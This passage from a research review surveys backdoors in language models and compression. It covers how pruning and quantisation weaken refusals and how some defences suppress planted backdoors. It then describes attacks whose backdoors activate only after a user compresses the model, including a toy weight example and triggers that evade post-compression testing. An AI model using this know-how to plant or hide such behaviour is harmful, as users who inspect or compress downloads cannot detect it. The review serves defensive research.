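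*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for text models. Dynamic pruning skips parts of the model chosen separately for each input, and this version keeps the circuits that matter for refusal. With 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat pruned, the model failed to refuse 21.6% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 35.3% under ordinary dynamic pruning. The two studies used different models and ways of finding the important parts, so they don't show whether sparing particular layers would protect refusals in general.

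Removing whole layers reduces refusals more. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two to seven layers from each of four small chat models, choosing the layers that changed their input least. The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts from XSTest before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

Dhoka and colleagues also report a balanced score, the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0.5. Llama-3.2-1B kept 75% of its original score of 0.83, but only 39% of its margin above 0.5.

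The refusal count relied on 27 phrases and missed some refusals because the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. It also classed nonsense as an answer. The pruned models had lost nearly all their ability to call software functions or solve maths problems, so some of the responses not counted as refusals may have been garbled text.

### When the overall safety score hides the change

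von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared seven compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their safety score averages three results relative to the uncompressed model: refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, scored so that a higher number is better.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | XSTest | Combined safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 87.0% | 57.0 | 100 |
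| Wanda, 50% | 77.9% | 61.5 | 100.7 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 59.5% | 65.0 | 95.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.1% | 59.5 | 98.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 88.7% | 62.0 | 84.4 |

The stricter pruning pattern reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests by 27 points, but the combined score fell by only about four. The pruned models seem to refuse fewer prompts of every kind, and the gain on harmless prompts offsets the loss on harmful ones. The 4-bit methods left refusals of harmful requests intact on this model.

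The jailbreak part of the score is doubtful. Human labels matched the automatic judge on only 61.5% of a small sample of jailbreak answers. Several jailbreak figures are also identical, to two decimal places, to harmful-request figures for other compressed models, which looks like a copying error. The combined score includes these figures, so the problems weaken the paper's finding that safety is unrelated to retained ability (a rank correlation of −0.04 across 17 compressed models).

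Pruning can also increase refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning aimed at the weights that produce harmful text. Afterwards, models with alignment training refused more often, while models without it refused less often. When the researchers disabled the pruned models' refusal mechanism, the reduction in harm persisted in Llama's chat model but not in Mistral's, where pruning had apparently worked by making the model refuse more. DeCNIP's developers did not run the equivalent test on their edited models.

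### Good text after quantisation does not mean intact refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether checking the quality of a quantised model's writing can replace safety tests. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The formats include seven levels of GGUF, which is often used to run models on personal computers, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference answer.

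A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this rule and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. These are some of them:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
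| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, lowest level (Q2_K) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no quality measure consistently predicted changes in safety. The three highest-precision GGUF levels were much safer, changing refusals by less than 3 points.

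The size of these drops depends partly on how refusals are counted. The GPTQ models' refusal rates fell by up to 68 points in the main table, but by at most 51 when a language model judged the responses. At one low GGUF level (Q3_K_S), no change exceeded 8.2 points by the judge's count, so the hidden danger listed there, with a drop of 13.6 points, would not meet the 10-point rule. For one quantised Mistral model, the refusal rates from phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points.

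The quantised models that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A phrase list that suits the original model may therefore miss more refusals after compression. The judge still found losses of over 50 points in the worst cases, so phrase matching does not explain the whole loss.

The direction that separates refusal from compliance stayed almost the same in every quantised model tested, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even where refusal rates had fallen sharply. A defender therefore can't treat an intact refusal direction as evidence that the model still refuses.

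### Why planted refusals resist removal

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that planted refusals were harder to suppress than most other backdoors. They used sparse autoencoders to find five features shared by several backdoors in Qwen3-8B, then tried two ways of suppressing them, neither of which involved compression.

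The first method fine-tunes the model on poisoned data while blocking the shared features, which makes it harder for the backdoor to form. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the attack success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%, and of a backdoor that prints a fixed threat from 100% to 0%. It worked less well against refusal backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is "likely" because planted refusals overlap with the model's ordinary safety and instruction-following mechanisms.

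The second is to suppress one feature at a time in a finished model. The average column below is calculated over the five features.

| Planted behaviour | Fall in ASR, best feature | Fall in ASR, average of five features |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98% | 71% |
| Fixed threat | 100% | 62% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 49% |
| Refusal | 100% | 48% |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 96% | 20% |
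| Wrong sentiment label, edited into the weights | 42% | 16% |

One feature removed the planted refusals completely, and the sentiment backdoors were harder to suppress on average. The claim about refusals therefore rests mainly on the fine-tuning results. The paper uses MMLU to check for side effects of that fine-tuning, but MMLU doesn't measure whether legitimate refusals were weakened.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that planted and ordinary refusal directions overlap in Qwen, which more directly supports the shared-machinery explanation.

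In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied refusals in models without backdoors. They found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests across many tasks, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary from task to task and occupy more directions. Deleting the single direction therefore disrupts legitimate refusals and fixes mistaken ones only by accident. Planted refusals could resemble either type. If they use the single direction, deleting it makes the model less safe. If they behave like mistaken refusals, a defender may have to remove several directions. They also found that legitimate and mistaken refusals separate in the early layers, so an edit in later layers might be able to change one without the other, but they did not test this on backdoors.

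The BackdoorLLM results seem to show the opposite, because Wanda pruning weakened planted refusals but not jailbreaks. Planted and legitimate refusals may rely on the same parts of the model, which could explain both results. A method that weakens all refusals would then easily suppress the planted ones, but it would be harder to suppress them with a method designed to preserve legitimate refusals.

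### What a defence study should report

One way to stop a broken model from looking safe is to combine the measurements. *INSEP* (2026), which describes a defence against people who delete a model's refusal direction, uses

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − false refusals) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU).

Coherence is the share of responses without gibberish or endless repetition. If a compressed model has a harm rate of 5%, coherence of 50%, directness of 90%, false refusals of 10%, and 90% of its original MMLU score, its overall score is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43. The overall score cannot exceed the smallest of the three quality terms, so low harm cannot make up for the incoherence.

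A single score doesn't show which failure occurred, so a study should also report the score's components. The judge should recognise a refusal however it is worded and should rate coherence separately from harm. The study should give the number of answers behind each percentage, because some rates use only part of the test set. *ToxScreen*, for example, calculates its entity-steering attack success rate (ASR) only from answers that discuss the entity. For a refusal backdoor, the attack succeeds when the model refuses a harmless request, so the ASR without the trigger equals the false refusal rate.

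The table below is a template for reporting results on a jailbreak backdoor. Each cell should give the value before and after compression. Only the first row is filled in, and its numbers are invented.

| Setting | ASR with trigger | ASR without trigger | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Incoherent answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise (illustrative numbers) | 90% → 45% | 10% → 5% | 90% → 45% | 6% → 3% | 0% → 50% | 60% → 43% |
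| Uniform, same loss of MMLU | | | | | | |
| Same operators on random layers | | | | | | |
| Clean control model, compressed the same way | | | | | | |

In the filled row, the ASR halves only because half of all answers are now nonsense. Among triggered harmful requests that still get a coherent response, the model complies with 90% (45 of 50), the same rate as before. Refusal-phrase matching would count the nonsense as compliance and give the same model an ASR of 95%.

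## Backdoors that compression switches on

The defences so far try to remove a working backdoor by compressing the model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that stays inactive until someone compresses the model. This is the most serious objection to compression as a defence, because a cautious user who pruned or quantised every download would activate these backdoors.

### Inspection and deployment use different weights

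Tests of a released model are run on its original weights W, but a user who compresses the model runs different weights, W′. An attacker who controls W and can roughly predict how users will compress it can search for a W that behaves well but produces a W′ that behaves badly.

The earlier toy example included a trigger entry of 0.27 that was harmless until rounding raised it to 0.5. Pruning can have a similar effect. Suppose two weights, 0.4 and −0.2, feed the same output, and the planted behaviour occurs when that output exceeds 0.3. Together they give 0.2, so the behaviour does not occur. Pruning every weight with magnitude below 0.3 removes the −0.2, which raises the output to 0.4 and activates the behaviour.

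In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) showed that compression can switch on backdoors planted in image classifiers. Before compression, their networks labelled at least 91% of triggered images correctly. After 8-bit quantisation, the average attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9%, depending on the network and dataset.

Many of the later attacks on language models need no trigger in the input, because compression acts as the trigger. The compressed model can misbehave on any suitable request, and ASR is the share of those requests on which it does.

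### What pruning did to Llama 3.1 8B

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built models to misbehave after pruning with any of the three methods in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The methods are magnitude pruning and Wanda, both covered in earlier sections, and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

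For the jailbreak version, they sent each model 300 harmful requests and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 5, counting a 4 or 5 as a success. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, next to those for the original model under the same pruning:

| Pruning | ASR, attacked model | ASR, original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 92.3% | 9.0% |
| Wanda, 20% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
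| Wanda, 50% | 92.3% | 16.3% |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 63.7% | 29.3% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0% | 14.3% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 19.3% | 18.7% |

Before pruning, the attacked model looked safer than the original, so a careful user might have preferred it. Wanda at 50%, which weakened planted refusals in BackdoorLLM, produced one of the worst results here. SparseGPT activated the behaviour much less. In the last row it did not activate it at all, since the original model did almost as badly. This weaker effect was specific to Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the ASR after SparseGPT was between 51% and 93%.

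The attack also worked for other behaviours. After pruning with Wanda at 50%, the share of ordinary questions that a Llama model refused rose from 0.5% to 97.3%, and a model built to mention McDonald's did so in 98.8% of its answers, up from 0.1%. Quantising a pruned model didn't reliably switch the behaviour off. In Qwen, 4-bit quantisation lowered the jailbreak ASR from 76.7% to 69.3% after Wanda and raised it from 50.7% to 64.7% after SparseGPT.

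*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack so that quantisation, pruning or merging can each activate the backdoor in a single released model. The attack success rate was at least 20% in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behaviour and transformation.

Some of those transformations have also been used as defences. Merging one attacked Llama model in equal parts with a clean fine-tuned model raised the ASR from 1% to 100%. The same attacked model had an ASR of 98% after BitDelta, the 1-bit method that Liu, Sun and colleagues used to suppress ordinary backdoors.

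### Low rank as a switch, and the ordinary backdoors beside it

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, showed that rank reduction can also activate a backdoor. Their backdoors have a trigger, either a white square in an image or a special word in a question for Phi-2, a small language model. They also trained control models with a backdoor that works with or without compression.

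| Model | Compression | ASR, control: before → after | ASR, compression-activated: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | last layer, rank 10 to 8 | 97.0% → 97.0% | 10.1% → 96.2% |
| ResNet18 (images) | last layer, rank 10 to 8 | 98.6% → 98.6% | 10.0% → 98.4% |
| Phi-2 | rank 2560 to 1500 | 100% → 100% | 45.5% → 86.0% |
| Phi-2 | 20% pruned | 100% → 100% | 32.0% → 99.3% |

The control backdoors kept an ASR of 97% or more at every rank and sparsity in the main results. This is weaker evidence than it looks that ordinary backdoors survive compression, because Evans and Tanner also trained the controls to respond to the trigger when compressed, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't necessarily do. The results also cover only rank reduction and pruning, so the INT4 results described earlier are still the better evidence that ordinary backdoors survive quantisation.

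The Phi-2 backdoors were not well hidden either, since they already worked on a third to almost half of triggered questions before compression. Pruning also cut Phi-2's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%.

The same paper gives a limit below which compression can't activate anything. For a given input, let γ be the lead of the correct answer's score over the next best. The answer can change only if

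γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change to the weights and L measures how quickly the scores can move when the weights change. In one ResNet18 example, γ was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, so the answer could not change. It did change at 17%.

The limit would be hard to use as a safety guarantee because it applies to one input at a time, and the inputs that matter contain a trigger the defender doesn't know. L is also only an estimate. Pruning a tenth of the weights also saves little memory.

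### Testing the model in the form that will run

Tian and colleagues recommend running security tests on the compressed model. This should work well against the jailbreaks in the first table, because a model that answers 92% of harmful requests after pruning would fail any basic safety test.

Testing a model after compression works less well when the attacker also uses a trigger. In one of their three scenarios, Zhan and colleagues made models that reply in Chinese only when compressed and given a prompt containing a certain three-word phrase. Their compressed Llama models replied in Chinese to at most 2% of prompts without the phrase and up to 97% of prompts with it. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would find nothing wrong before or after compression.

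Backdoor detection tools may also stop working after compression. *Quantization Blindspots* tested five of them on image classifiers with ordinary backdoors. INT8 quantisation cut detections from 2 in 10 tests to none, although the backdoors still worked. However, four of the five tools had already failed at full precision.

Neural Cleanse, the detector that had worked, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose a given class, and flags any class that needs an unusually small one. At full precision on one dataset, the backdoor's class needed a change of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After INT8 quantisation, the search returned 27.9 for every class. The paper attributes this to the uneven surface that rounding creates, which gives the search no useful direction. The identical values suggest that the search had broken down completely. The network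 itself had barely changed, since its accuracy and ASR matched the full-precision figures to one decimal place, so a search designed for quantised weights might still find the backdoor. At INT4, Neural Cleanse did detect the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, but not in the other network.

*Quantization Blindspots* advises running detection tools before quantising, while Tian and colleagues advise testing afterwards. Each recommendation is right for the backdoors studied, so a defender needs to check the model both before and after quantising.

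### Repairing a quantised model with ReQOR

A user who has the full-precision model can use it as a reference, because a quantisation-activated backdoor is inactive in it. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares the quantised and full-precision models one weight matrix at a time. It runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts and also feeds each matrix's input to the full-precision version of that matrix. Both versions get the same input, so any difference in output comes from rounding that matrix and not from errors earlier in the model.

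They then use SVD to find the main directions of those differences, and restore the full-precision output along the strongest r of them:

repaired output = quantised output + P(full-precision output − quantised output),

where P keeps only the chosen directions. At full span, P keeps every direction that appeared on the 50 prompts. The correction is stored as a small adapter, so the full-precision model isn't needed afterwards.

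The hardest test was an attack that distorts the rounding grid itself. These are averages over the eight cases in which it succeeded:

| Model | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| Quantised, no defence | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, full span | 0.3% | 64.0% |

QuantGuard, an earlier defence, adjusts whether each weight rounds up or down. Seo and colleagues suggest that it fails here because choosing between grid points can't help much when the grid is wrong. On three older attacks, it did about as well as ReQOR. Across 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, QuantGuard left an ASR below 4% in all but one, where it left 63%. Full-span ReQOR left an ASR below 4% in all but two, and its worst result was 11%. The developers of a competing method reported these figures for QuantGuard.

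ReQOR also passed a control that many defences in earlier sections lacked. In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions cut the ASR to 0%, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 64%, 12% and 85%, only slightly below the undefended models. The choice of directions therefore mattered far more than their number. Seo and colleagues gave every matrix the same rank and did not test whether some layers need more repair than others.

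Full-span repair raised the average size of the quantised models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. The same models took up 9.74 GiB in 32-bit form, so they would need about 4.87 GiB in the usual 16-bit form. A user with that much memory could skip quantisation and avoid the problem. The rank-32 version is more useful because it takes up only 2.90 GiB.

ReQOR assumes that the full-precision model is trustworthy. If that model contains an ordinary backdoor, the repair will tend to preserve it and may undo any weakening from quantisation. ReQOR also can't help someone who downloads an already quantised model without a full-precision version to compare it with. Seo and colleagues note that they did not test attackers who know about the method and hide the difference between the two versions on harmless prompts.

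### One defence for both kinds of backdoor

Most defences handle either ordinary backdoors or compression-activated ones. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu et al., CVPR 2026) aims to handle both, but only in image classifiers.

The method first trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean images. The class this copy favours is probably the attacker's target. Next, the method retrains the original network on a few clean images until the target class's score trails the best competing score by a set margin, normally 3. A trigger or compression step that shifts the scores by less than the margin can no longer change the answer. Finally, the method prunes the last-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most during retraining, then briefly fine-tunes the network.

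The table shows the ASR in a small image classifier, ResNet-18. The researchers applied each defence to the uncompressed network and then, for the last two columns, quantised the network to 8 bits or pruned half of it.

| Defence | Ordinary backdoors (average of nine) | Quantisation-activated | Pruning-activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 24.6% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
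| EFRAP (designed for quantisation) | 89.4% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by about half a point for the ordinary backdoors. Fine-Pruning, the method that started this line of work, was weak against both kinds of compression-activated backdoor.

The result would be hard to extend to chat models. The attacker's target in a classifier is one of a short list of classes, but a jailbreak backdoor can produce many different harmful answers, so there is no single score to lower. The method might still work on language models that only sort text into categories, such as safety filters, but Yang and colleagues did not test any.

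### Would an unpredictable setting help?

A compression-activated backdoor depends on the attacker's guess about how users will compress the model. If everyone uses Wanda at 50% sparsity on every layer, the attacker can test the backdoor under that setting before releasing the model. If a defender varied the method and strength across layers, perhaps at random, the attacker could not test the exact configuration in advance.

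Attacks built for one kind of compression often fail under another, which is some evidence for layer-wise compression as a defence. Zhan and colleagues reproduced a quantisation attack that had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% after 4-bit quantisation but only 1% after Wanda pruning. The pruning attack of Egashira and colleagues had an ASR of 67% after Wanda but 8% after quantisation. An attacker who prepared for only one operator could therefore fail against a defender who used another. If the defender used both operators in different layers, the attack might work only partly.

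Varying the strength within one kind of compression seems to offer much less protection. Tian and colleagues tested this in image networks, where the victims used an automatic tool that picks a different pruning rate for each layer and the attacker did not control its choices. The attack still worked, and it was nearly as effective when the attacker knew only a plausible range for the overall rate. In a smaller set of tests, it also remained very effective when the victim used a different pruning method from the one the attacker expected. A layer-wise setting chosen by a standard tool is therefore fairly predictable.

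The results for language models are similar. Egashira and colleagues' attacker did not know which pruning method, sparsity or calibration text the user would choose, yet most combinations activated the attack in a single model. This is probably because pruning methods delete mostly the same weights. In the layer that Zhan and colleagues examined most closely, magnitude pruning would also remove over 90% of the weights that Wanda or SparseGPT removed. A layer pruned at 40% loses nearly all the weights it would have lost at 20%, so varying the rate between those levels would probably not protect the user.

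Very light pruning may not activate the backdoor. For one Llama model from Zhan and colleagues, the ASR under Wanda was 2% at 10% sparsity, 47% at 20% and 98% at 30%. A layer-wise setting that left many layers almost untouched might therefore not activate the backdoor either, but it would also do little against an ordinary one.

Removing whole layers comes closest to testing an unpredictable choice of layers, because the attacker can't know which ones a user's method will drop. When Zhan and colleagues removed about a tenth of the layers, the jailbreak attack success rate still rose to between 65% and 95% across four models, but the backdoor behaviour of inserting a brand name appeared in only 4% to 36% of answers. It may be easier to disrupt a model's refusals than to switch on an unrelated behaviour.

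An attacker can also design a backdoor to be activated by compression in general. The same Llama model had an ASR of 96% to 99% under three SVD-based methods that the attack did not target. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, without compression, raised the ASR to 71% within 100 steps. If almost any change to the weights activates the backdoor, randomising the change offers little protection.

The layers a defender would most want to compress may also be those where compression is most likely to activate a hidden backdoor. Evans and Tanner estimated how small a change to each layer of Phi-2 could alter its answers, and found that later layers were more sensitive. Fu and Gao found that late layers were the best place to remove an ordinary backdoor from a different small model. Two small models are thin evidence that these patterns hold more widely.

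No published study seems to have tested a layer-wise mixture of operators, or strengths drawn at random for each layer, against a compression-activated backdoor. Egashira and colleagues have released their code, so the experiment is feasible. Researchers could prune one attacked model many times, drawing a random sparsity for each layer, and compare the ASRs with those from uniform pruning at the same MMLU score. Pruning the original, unattacked model in the same ways would show how much of any rise in ASR comes from pruning alone. The spread of results would matter as much as the average, because each random setting produces a new model that the defender has to test.
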